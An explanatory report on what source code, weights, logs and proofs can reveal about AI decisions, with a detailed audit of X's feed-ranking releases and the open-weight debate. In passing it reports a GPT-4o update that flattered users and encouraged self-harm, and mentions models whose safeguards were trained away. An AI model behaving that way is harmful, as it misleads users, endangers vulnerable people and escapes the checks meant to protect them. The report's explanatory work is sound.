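# Explaining the decisions of complex AI models, with or without their source code

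## What counts as explaining a model's decision?

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account of why the system gave one output rather than another. Lenders, employers, hospitals and social media companies use such systems to score loan applications, screen job candidates, read scans and rank posts. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers run a program over many examples, and the program adjusts a set of numbers until its outputs fit those examples, so nobody writes the decision rules by hand. The resulting model can perform well even when its makers can't say why it rejected a particular person. People often respond by demanding the source code, the program that people wrote, but whether the code would help depends on what they want to know.

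The computer scientist Ed Felten writes in a Princeton CITP blog post, *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), that discussions of explainability are often frustrating because people mean different things when they ask for an explanation.

### The parts of a deployed system

A system in use has at least six layers, though people speak of "the algorithm" as if it were one object. Most of these layers can change while the others stay the same.

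- Source code fixes the procedure: which calculations the computer performs, and in what order, during training and afterwards. It does not contain what the model learned.
- Weights are the numbers that training produced. They largely fix how the model turns an input into an output.
- Training data are the examples. They shape the weights and then usually drop out of the running system, but they account for much of why the weights have the values they have. de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, gives the case of university admissions: if prejudiced staff labelled women "unfit" in the past records, the model built on those records will carry the prejudice forward.
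- Configuration covers the settings that apply when the system runs, such as thresholds, switches and, for a language model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Operators often store these outside the code and can change them without touching code or weights.
- The input of the moment is whatever the system received in this one case. For a language model that includes the conversation so far and any documents the system fetched.
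- Logs are the records of what went in, what came out and which versions were running. They have no influence on the decision itself, but they limit what anyone can establish about it later.

The list is longer for AI agents, which are systems that let a language model carry out tasks with software tools. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) lists seven things that an agent's behaviour depends on: source, model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. He adds that if the team has frozen the model version, keeps the prompts in the same repository as the code, and allows no outside lookups or changing tools, the source version identifies the whole combination, and more elaborate records add nothing.

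### One program, two decisions

Suppose a bank's program computes

w1 × income + w2 × debt + b

and approves the loan when the result is zero or above. The weights are w1, w2 and b. An applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, in tens of thousands of euros. With weights (1, −1, −0.5) the program computes 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 and approves. With weights (1, −2, 0.5) it computes 3 − 4 + 0.5 = −0.5 and refuses. The code is identical, down to the last character.

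Someone who has only the code can tell that the bank considers only income and debt, but not whether debt counts against the applicant or how heavily. Even the code and weights together may not be enough to explain a decision, because the bank may keep the approval threshold in a separate settings file. If somebody changes that threshold from zero to −0.5, the model with the second set of weights approves the same applicant it previously rejected.

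Anyone who has the weights and the threshold can work out this model's decisions on paper. Under the second set, a euro of debt counts twice as much as a euro of income, and the applicant would have got the loan with €2,500 less debt or €5,000 more income. For Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, understanding a model requires at least the ability to work out in one's head how it would respond to other inputs. They take this idea from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls it simulatability.

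Even the effect of a single variable can be hard to make sense of when every number is legible. Selbst and Barocas list the properties that make a model easier to understand: the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, it always moves in the same direction, it never jumps, and there are few inputs. Their counterexample is a credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for under six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and those in the next bracket, up to about three and a half years, got 27. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years.

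Large language models have billions of weights. Reading a billion numbers at one per second would take more than thirty years, but the bigger problem is working out what each weight means. In the loan formula, w2 has a clear meaning because it multiplies debt. In a deep neural network, nearly every weight multiplies a quantity produced by other weights, and that quantity may not correspond to anything people have a word for. What one weight contributes also depends on the others and on the input. A printout of the weights would therefore be complete disclosure but convey almost no understanding. Researchers can run experiments on the weights, but that is different from reading them. Selbst and Barocas note that the naming problem is milder in lending, because experts usually choose the inputs by hand, and everyone understands an input like "length of employment".

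### Four requests that sound alike

An applicant who asks a bank why it refused her could want to know any of four things. She may want to know which version of the model handled her application, and with which figures and settings. She may also want to know how the system computed its output, why it refused her rather than approving her, or whether the refusal was justified. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

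Traceability is the usual name for being able to answer "what happened". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. A bank with good logs can show that the program received the figures 3 and 2, applied the second set of weights with a threshold of zero, and returned −0.5. It can also run the case again. If the model had a billion weights, the logs could be just as complete, but nobody reading them would know why the score was negative.

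Even this modest request often goes unmet. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build and run software and AI systems. He found none that by default records a fingerprint, a code computed from the contents so that any change shows, covering the whole combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 assign version numbers by default, but behind labels that someone can later reassign. The survey is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it grades what the documentation describes, which may differ from what a careful customer sets up. But it does cover the ordinary case, in which nobody planned for an inquiry.

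The computation can be public even when the trace is missing. If the bank publishes its formula and weights but keeps no logs, anyone can check the arithmetic, but nobody can show whether the program received the applicant's real debt or a typing error. For a large neural network, a list of every multiplication would explain correctly and in full how the network reached its decision, but it wouldn't show the applicant which fact about her mattered.

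She might find that out without seeing the weights or logs. If she kept a copy of her form, she can resubmit it with a debt of 1.75 and see the refusal become an approval, assuming the bank has not changed the system in the meantime. This gives her a counterfactual explanation, a statement of the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. It is seldom the only true one. An income of 3.5 would also have reversed the decision, and which change is "smallest" depends on how one weighs a euro of debt against a euro of income. Taylor imagined a points system with eight factors in which an applicant falls one point short. A lender could truthfully give each of the eight as the main reason, since an improvement in any of them would have reversed the result.

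Explaining a decision does not justify it. Redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, is a very easy rule to understand. A lender could keep perfect logs and tell every refused applicant that an address across the road would have got the loan, but that would not make the rule defensible. Conversely, a large gap in refusal rates between groups can give grounds for suspecting discrimination before anyone has explained a decision. As Selbst and Barocas point out, an individual applicant cannot see such a gap, because the notice she receives covers only her own case.

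The literature labels these requests inconsistently, and the word "why" causes most of the confusion. Selbst and Barocas distinguish outcome-based explanations, which give the facts that proved relevant to one decision, from logic-based explanations, which describe the rules. Neither kind covers whether the rules are good. The US standards agency NIST uses a different scheme in its risk management framework, which is now under revision. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how", and interpretability covers "why", including what the output means to the user. A slide presentation by Selbst (2023) also uses what, how and why, but his "why" is the normative question of whether the rules are good, so an organisation could fully answer NIST's "why" without answering his. He holds that neither US credit law nor the European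 Union's data protection regulation addresses that question.

### Why people cannot see how a system decides

A system is opaque when people cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* traces opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity. An owner may withhold the details. Most people could not read the code even if the owner disclosed it. And a model may be too large and entangled for a specialist with full access to follow.

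Disclosing a model's source code removes the secrecy, but it doesn't make the model less complex or give people the expertise to understand it. Training can reduce the lack of expertise, and so can money, since a court or a consumer group can hire someone who reads code.

Selbst and Barocas build on Burrell's list. They first distinguish two kinds of secrecy: people may not know how a system works, or they may not know that it exists. The second kind is common. A Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, *Transparency and Accountability*, cites a 2015 study in which 62 percent of Facebook users did not know that the company filtered their feeds. Participants often assumed that friends had chosen to leave them out. Contrary to much of the public debate, Selbst and Barocas also argue that neither secrecy nor the need for expertise has much to do with machine learning. A loan officer with a private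 rule of thumb is just as secretive. Owners also sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a costly discovery or stopping applicants from gaming the score.

On their account, machine learning is different because its models can be inscrutable and can be non-intuitive. An inscrutable model has rules so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. A non-intuitive model may be simple, but it rests on a statistical pattern that nobody can sensibly explain. One of their examples is a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The rule fits in one sentence, but inspecting it does not settle whether an employer should use it in hiring.

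A plausible story is a weak test of an explanation. Researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies in photographs relied on snow in the background. People readily explain this by saying that wolves live where it snows. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the finding but disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, until they looked it up. They concluded that a story about huskies in the snow would have been just as compelling.

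The two problems therefore need different remedies. People need a usable description of the rules when a model is inscrutable, but for a non-intuitive pattern they need to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas would look for those reasons in the history of the model's development: what the developers tried, what they rejected and what constraints they worked under. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) works towards a fuller taxonomy and likewise holds that no single strategy for transparency is best everywhere.

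### Who asks, and what they can get to see

People refused a loan or a job mostly need something they can check, contest or act on. Some also want an explanation as a matter of respect, whether or not it is useful. Selbst and Barocas are wary of giving people only advice on how to do better next time, because such advice takes the decision rule as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

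Professionals who work with a system want other things. The Carnegie Mellon chapter reports that radiologists asked how an AI system for cancer prognosis compares with human experts, what data it was trained on, where it is too sensitive, and whether it has information they lack. Few of these questions concern a single output. Engineers want to find and fix faults. Judges need reasons they can test in a particular dispute. Deeks (2019) argues that judges should demand such reasons, and that courts could thereby work out case by case what an adequate explanation is.

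In this report, auditors examine a system from outside the organisation that uses it, validators check it independently from within, and investigators reconstruct a past event. Auditors and validators usually ask how a system behaves across many cases, whereas investigators need the trace of a single case.

*Can AI Explain Itself?* (2020), a law firm's summary of a NIST draft, lists five purposes of explanation: informing a user, winning acceptance from society, supporting compliance checks, helping developers, and benefiting the system's owner. These purposes can conflict. For example, an explanation designed to win acceptance can succeed without being true. According to the summary, the draft guards against this with a separate principle that an explanation must correctly reflect the process that generated the output, even if some audiences get a simpler version. Researchers call this property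 faithfulness. It is hard to check because a false account of a model's reasoning can sound as sensible as a true one.

How much a person can find out also depends on access, which comes in three kinds. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs. The refused applicant had this kind of access when she resubmitted her form. De Laat observes that such testing is laborious and yields limited information. With white-box access, a person can inspect the weights, the model's internal activity while it runs, and its gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, training data, development records and internal test results. Someone can have full white-box access and still not know why the developers chose to predict missed payments rather than, say, bankruptcy.

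de Laat's own view is that any call for transparency has to specify what the organisation should disclose and to whom. He starts from total openness towards the public and retreats from it, because published data can expose private lives, published rules invite gaming, and companies lose their competitive edge. He ends by reserving full transparency for oversight bodies. Since those bodies would run into complexity like everyone else, he would also have developers favour models that people can interpret, even at some cost in accuracy.

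## What does publishing the source code show?

People who want to hold an automated system to account often ask for its source code first. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing code is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a process was fair. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code that ranks posts on the social network X, cite two of the article's reasons why disclosure is not sufficient. Source code rarely shows how a particular decision came about, because a program's behaviour also depends on its inputs and operating conditions. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code an organisation publishes is the code it runs.

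Reading code without running it, which programmers call static analysis, also has a limit in principle. Under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no general method can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, such as approving an applicant who has no income. Reviewers can still settle the question for many individual programs, including the bank's one-line loan formula.

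### Proving that the declared program ran

Disclosure is unnecessary for some purposes because an organisation can use cryptography to prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues propose doing this by combining two standard tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its program, weights and threshold. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents from outside, and the bank cannot swap them later without detection.
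2. For each applicant, the bank makes a second commitment, this time to the figures it used, and announces its decision.
3. The bank adds a zero-knowledge proof. This is a file that convinces anyone who checks it that the sealed program turns the sealed figures into that decision, without disclosing anything else about either.
4. The applicant gets the key to the envelope with her own figures, so that she can look for mistakes. If the case goes to court, the judge can order the bank to open the first envelope as well, and the commitment shows whether the bank has handed over the program it originally sealed.

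A bank that passes these checks has shown what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity: it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The checks would expose a manager who set a stricter threshold for an applicant he disliked, or a bank that invented a rule after an applicant complained. They don't test whether the rule is good, so a lender that redlines could pass all of them. The refused applicant still doesn't learn why her figures led to a refusal. The bank could also prove particular facts about the sealed rule, such as that it doesn't use applicants' addresses, but somebody has to choose those facts beforehand.

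Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, because the organisation has to put every arithmetic step of the program into a form the proof system can handle. This is easy for a loan formula but hard for a model with billions of weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that one run of a language model with 13 billion weights could be proved in under fifteen minutes. X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts whenever a user opens the feed, so at a similar speed a platform could prove only a small sample of its rankings. Faster methods would let it prove more of them, but each proof would still establish only that certain weights produced a certain output.

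### X's feed-ranking code, 2023 to 2026

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The code assembles the "For You" feed, which users see by default. X has published it in five main instalments:

- On 31 March 2023, Twitter released much of the pipeline but kept back the trained models and the data.
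- In September 2025, X updated the same repository (the online store that holds a project's code and its history). A single change added 65,319 lines and brought in Grok, X's own large language model, to label posts.
- On 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, X opened a new repository for a rewritten system. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, now did the ranking. X withheld the scoring weights "for security reasons".
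- On 15 May 2026, X added a small pre-trained version of its ranking model, Phoenix, with a script to run it.
- On 13 August 2026, X added the scoring weights, much of the filtering code, and the code with which it trains and runs Phoenix.

Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised in January to repeat the release every four weeks. The public code already differed from the production code before that promise. Bekavac and Mayer note that Musk spoke in March 2023 of updating the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the first repository received only two substantive updates in two and a half years.

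The 2023 release already showed that the most informative numbers can be stored outside the code. The system predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on, then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered these weights the most important thing Twitter had revealed, and pointed out that they weren't in the code. Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them there, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

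*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes a statement in which Twitter said it had decided not to release training data or model weights for reasons of user safety and privacy. Narayanan wrote that without the models, nobody outside Twitter could find out why it had recommended a certain tweet to a certain user. He also considered data much more important than code here. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

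Accounts differ even on the weights that Twitter published. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported days after the release that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets. Engadget repeated the 27-retweet figure in 2026, but Bekavac and Mayer say a reply is worth 27 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights that replaced the original ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the same values for likes and replies. With Landian's weights, a reply is worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets, so Bekavac and Mayer's figure is right for the later version. Messing probably read the earlier one, since Narayanan mentions that Twitter had already updated the file once. If so, Twitter halved the value of a reply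 soon after the release by editing one number.

The 2023 code showed people details that Twitter had not announced. Twitter multiplied the score of a tweet from a paid blue-tick subscriber by four for the subscriber's followers and by two for other users. The code also labelled tweets by Elon Musk and by people on lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans, so that staff could measure how changes affected them. Twitter then deleted the labels from the public code, but they remain in the repository's history.

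People also misread the code. According to Messing, some claimed that Twitter was suppressing tweets about Ukraine, but those lines belonged to Spaces, its audio chat product. Others thought the settings for retrieving tweets were the ranking weights. Even someone who reads the blue-tick multiplier correctly can't tell from it how much the multiplier affects a tweet's reach. Narayanan warned that doubling a score doesn't double a tweet's audience, because reach depends on how users react and how the system responds to them in turn. Twitter itself could know the effect only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

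### Walking backwards through 615,000 lines

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version. Few audits inspect source code directly. In a 2025 review that Bekavac and Mayer cite, only one of 176 algorithm audits had done so, and it concerned news apps rather than a recommender system.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, so they did not read it from top to bottom. They used what they call a backwards walk, which starts at the finished feed and follows each decision upstream. First they used X's help pages and public posts to list the components that X describes as live or recently changed. They entered the code at the point where it assembles the feed, and set aside everything that the running pipeline never calls. Then they traced each remaining signal to its origin, until the trail either ended inside the repository or led out of it. Finally they graded every component and recorded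 each trail that left the release as a dead-end. The grades form four classes:

| Class | What a reader can establish | Example in X's code |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The component's behaviour, from the code alone | The rule that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | What the code does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers scores for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
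| III: interface only | That a decision happens and which signals come out, but not how | Grok's labels for a post |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" content |

To show how the classes work, they trace a reply by a user with a blue tick as the system scores it for a viewer who doesn't follow her. The code retrieves the reply from one of about 35 sources, which settings outside the code switch on or off. It checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old, isn't a duplicate and hasn't already appeared in the viewer's feed. These rules are visible in the code. It then fetches the author's verification status, a similarity score and, if that layer is on, Grok's labels, all from services that X did not release. An external model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement. Further filters may remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as spam, gore, adult or violent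 content. A reader can trace all these steps in the code but can't tell from them whether the reply would reach the feed.

The audit lists 13 dead-ends. Three are in Class II: the values of the ranking weights, the switches that decide which components run, and the settings for a reputation score. Six are in Class III, including both ranking models and the process that produces Grok's labels. The other four are in Class IV: the definitions of those labels, the source of the evergreen table, the origin of the gold, grey and legacy verification flags, and an entire video product. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide what people see, and in what order, fall into the two least inspectable classes. This holds for the models the weights apply to, but it is slightly too strong overall, since their own table puts the ranking weights in Class II.

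They also found 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define. All 36 were in code left over from 2023 that the 2025 feed never calls, so they don't count as further dead-ends. One of these settings had once let verified authors bypass a filter. An auditor who didn't check which code was still in use would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer ran.

Some of their most useful results are questions that arise from the code but can't be answered from it. When the Grok layer is on, it labels each post's political leaning, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a programmer's comment, the label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the released code contradicts that. But the code can count how many posts of each kind a user was served and log the counts with the user's ID. What happens to those logs depends on systems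 outside the release. The explicit multipliers for blue ticks are gone, but verification status is still an input to the ranking model, and the code doesn't show whether paying for a tick still helps.

The release also does not define "slop", "spam" or "low quality", because Grok makes those judgements and the code receives only the result. A category's name is a poor guide to its criteria. For example, Bekavac and Mayer point to Meta's AI agent Muse, which reports that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist" that includes the sites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

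They recommend four additions to any such release. Production values for the settings would move Class II components into Class I. Documentation of the language model's prompts, training objectives and error rates would move its labels from Class III to Class II. A list of the pipelines that actually run would show which code is in use, and version numbers that match production would let auditors date their findings. Even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor who ran the model again on the same post might get a different label. X's system stores each label when it first produces it, so auditors would need the stored labels too.

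The auditors acknowledge the audit's limits. They read the code without running it, they can't say which paths are active in production, and X had already published its rewritten repository by the time they finished. They see their list of dead ends mainly as a set of precise requests that researchers could make under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to some non-public platform data.

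### Working the scoring formula

The formula itself fits on one line:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the model's estimate of the probability that this viewer will take a certain action, and each w is the weight X gives to that action. The September 2025 release has 30 weights, all of which default to 0.0. With these defaults, every post scores zero whatever the model predicts, so the published code alone can't rank posts. The release also includes nonzero defaults for some adjustments applied later. A post's score is multiplied by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account, and by 0.75 if the post is a reply. A reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow therefore keeps 0.5625 of its original score, but a score of zero stays at zero.

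Suppose the model predicts that a viewer will like post A with probability 0.20 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post B it predicts 0.04 and 0.02. Leaving all other actions aside, the published sets of weights give these scores:

| Weights | Post A | Post B | Higher in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 code defaults (like 0, reply 0) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Later 2023 file (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.235 | 0.290 | B |
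| August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.150 | 0.120 | A |

The posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same in every row. The 2023 and 2026 systems differ in many other ways, but changing the reply weight is enough to reverse the order.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, gives the August 2026 weights. The largest positive weight among the familiar actions is 20, for sharing a post by copying its link. The negative weights are much larger: −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have done, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Users overlooked this when they divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes.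 X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. In the example, a predicted report probability of 0.0002 would lower post A's score by 0.0468 to 0.1032, below post B's. The score would fall that far only for viewers whose predicted probability of reporting the post is that high.

Publishing numbers without the code would cause its own errors. Antipov reports that X reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author with a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. A reader with only these two numbers might expect successive posts to keep 100, 50 and 25 percent of their scores. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to help go through the repository, gives 100, 62.5, 43.75 and 34 percent. Those figures fit a different calculation, 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ for the post after n earlier ones, and only someone with the code can tell which calculation X published.

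### What the August 2026 release changed

The August release included several things that earlier critics had found missing. Anyone can now read the scoring weights and much of the filtering code. Antipov describes filters that keep a post with certain safety labels visible to the author's followers but hide it from non-followers. That would explain why some users keep their regular audience but suddenly stop getting new views. The code also contains a boost that can lift a post from an account with few followers to around 15th or 16th place in the feed.

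People still set the weights, discounts and boosts that turn the model's predictions into a feed, although X (2026) wrote in the introductory file for its May update that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That claim may be accurate for how the model estimates relevance.

X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Business Standard, relying on a TechCrunch report, says X did this to prevent bad actors from using the information to evade the rules or create spam. It is hard to tell exactly which systems X withheld, because the May release included a service with classifiers for spam and policy enforcement.

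It is less clear whether X has released the full ranking model. The small Phoenix model from May has two layers and is a download of about 3 gigabytes. In August, X added the code for training and serving Phoenix in production, with synthetic data and reduced configurations so that people outside X can try it. Neither Antipov's detailed account nor the other press reports mention the trained weights that X uses for its own users. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) relays X's statement that outside researchers independently trained and ran the scoring system before the release. This is good evidence that the program works. But a model that researchers train themselves has different weights from X's, so its rankings are not evidence of why X showed someone a post.

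### X's case and the researchers' objections

X presents the releases as a way for the public to check its conduct. When the January code came out, Musk said that people could now watch X struggle to improve a "dumb" algorithm, and that no other social media company did this. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, argued in August that users should be able to find out for themselves whether X is fair and whether it has secretly restricted their reach. He told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that people can run parts of the system, such as the ranker, outside the company, and he invited programmers to submit improvements.

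X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download summary statistics on the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. This may be more useful than the code to someone who wants to know what happened to her own posts, because it provides a partial trace, although it doesn't give the reason for a label.

Most of the published criticism concerns the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency, since nobody could use it to audit the system. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted to see the training data, which could be biased. The August release addresses the complaint about missing scoring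 weights but does not include the training data. It also can't resolve Thickstun's concern that decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers do not understand.

*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the media research institute Leibniz-HBI, locates political bias in the trained model as well. It argues that the model learned to favour whatever attracts attention, and that populist and right-wing actors attract a disproportionate share of it. This is plausible, but the code can neither confirm nor refute it. The institute also writes that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts. Messing is more cautious. He reports that the 2023 code measured how Musk's posts were doing, which engineers would need to know if they were boosting him, but he did not find the boost itself.

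Researchers could test such claims by observing the feed, but Messing pointed out that when Twitter published the code, it had just raised the price of its data access to $500,000 a year. Outsiders also cannot verify that X runs the published code. Commitments and proofs like those Kroll and colleagues describe would address that doubt, at least for a sample of rankings.

### A fault that code review did find

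Code review reveals more about conventional software, where programmers write the decision rules themselves. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to assess whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixture of several people's DNA. Prosecutors used its results in court while the city kept the code secret. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to let the defence examine the code. According to *Thousands of Criminal Cases in New York Relied on Disputed DNA Testing Techniques*, Kirchner's (2017) investigation for ProPublica, the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some of the data from its calculations. This could change the result, and users would not necessarily have known about it. The laboratory defended the tool as valid.

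Adams could find this step by reading the code because a programmer had written it there, and he could compare it with the method the laboratory had described. If a neural network had learned to disregard the same data, its source code would not have contained an instruction to do so.

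## What do published weights add?

Publishing a neural network's weights gives outsiders everything the network learned in training, which the source code doesn't contain. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the developer keeps everything else private. More than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD blog post *AI openness*.

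A weights file holds large tables of numbers, each labelled with its layer and its role in that layer. The file is useless without the architecture, a separate piece of code that specifies how to combine the tables. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Model Openness Framework* that the two need different licences, because the architecture is software and the weights are data.

A person reading one number a second would need about 2,200 years to read a model with 70 billion weights. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Even someone who read every number wouldn't know what they mean, because a label may show that a number belongs to the fortieth layer but not whether it has anything to do with debt or French grammar.

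### What outsiders can do with the weights

People who have the weights, and computers powerful enough to run them, can do several things that a company's website or paid service rarely allows:

- They can run the model privately. The developer doesn't see their tests and can't change the model between one test and the next.
- They can test it as often as they can afford to, since no provider can cap their questions or close their account.
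- They can compute its gradients and record its internal activity, meaning all the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output.
- They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, for instance to find out how easily a safeguard comes off.

Researchers have used these freedoms. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

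Published weights also preserve evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which protected users but meant that outsiders who depended on its servers could no longer test the faulty one. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues rightly count this permanence as a danger, because users can also remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy. But it also lets someone reconstructing a past decision run the same model again.

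The investigator still has to know which weights to run. Different people often make many rounds of changes to an open-weight model, and thousands of text models in circulation have had their safeguards deliberately trained away. If a company says only that its chatbot "uses Qwen", the investigator can't tell which weights produced a particular answer.

The weights also don't show how the rest of the product works. If a chatbot refuses a question, the refusal may come from the system prompt or from a separate filter that screens what users type. The same model, downloaded and run without the filter, might answer it. White and colleagues note that developers seldom disclose their guardrails, or whether they alter, filter or replace prompts and outputs. The weights also don't include the training data or a record of the choices developers made during training, and the argument over the word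 "open" is mostly about these.

### The dispute over "open"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, holds that open weights alone don't make an AI system open source. Its standard for AI requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the freedom to study includes understanding how the system generates its results. In its view, people can't exercise these freedoms without the training code and the training data, or a full account of the data if the law prevents the developer from distributing it. It considers intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, useful but not required.

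The Linux Foundation backs a scheme by White and colleagues that divides a complete release into 17 components and sorts them into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code used to prepare it, the intermediate checkpoints and a detailed research paper.

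Every required component must also have a suitable open licence, except the training data, which may have any licence or none. Many releases described as open fail this requirement because their licences restrict what people may do with the model. A restrictive licence is usually less of an obstacle to explaining a decision than a missing component. X published code for training its ranking model but apparently not the weights it uses for its own users, so its release would not reach even Class III.

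Recent releases cluster at the two ends of the scale:

| Kind of release | Examples from 2025 and 2026 | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Weights, training data, training code |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Training data and the full training process |
| Fully open | OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3, both from Ai2 | The prompts, filters and settings of products that others build on the model |

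Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit research institute in Seattle. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that, unlike most open-weight models, Ai2's Olmo models come with the full training data, the training process and the checkpoints. InfoQ (2025) reports that researchers can start from any Olmo 3 checkpoint and try different data or training objectives.

James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, calls releasing weights without the other components "open distribution". He argues that people can run such a model but can't see how the developer built it, what it learned from, or why it behaves as it does. He names Class I as the standard to aim for. However, Stanford HAI would accept a thoroughly documented, auditable account in place of the training data, while White and colleagues require the data itself. With only a description, nobody can search the data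 for the document from which a model learned a false claim.

*Who gets to understand AI?* (Ai2, 2026) supports the case for full openness with examples of research. One group used Olmo's weights, internal activity and training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses, and to check whether the model relies on information as recent as claimed. Another used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Ai2 makes the Olmo models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the second study clearly needed the training data. Without it, researchers could have suspected that the model had seen the questions, but they couldn't have found the copies.

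Others think weights alone allow useful scrutiny. The OECD post says that independent experts can use them to evaluate a model's risks, biases and vulnerabilities. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that developers may have legitimate reasons, such as privacy or competition, to withhold other components, and ask them to be precise about what they are releasing. Even the Open Source Initiative acknowledges that weights may be enough for some low-stakes uses.

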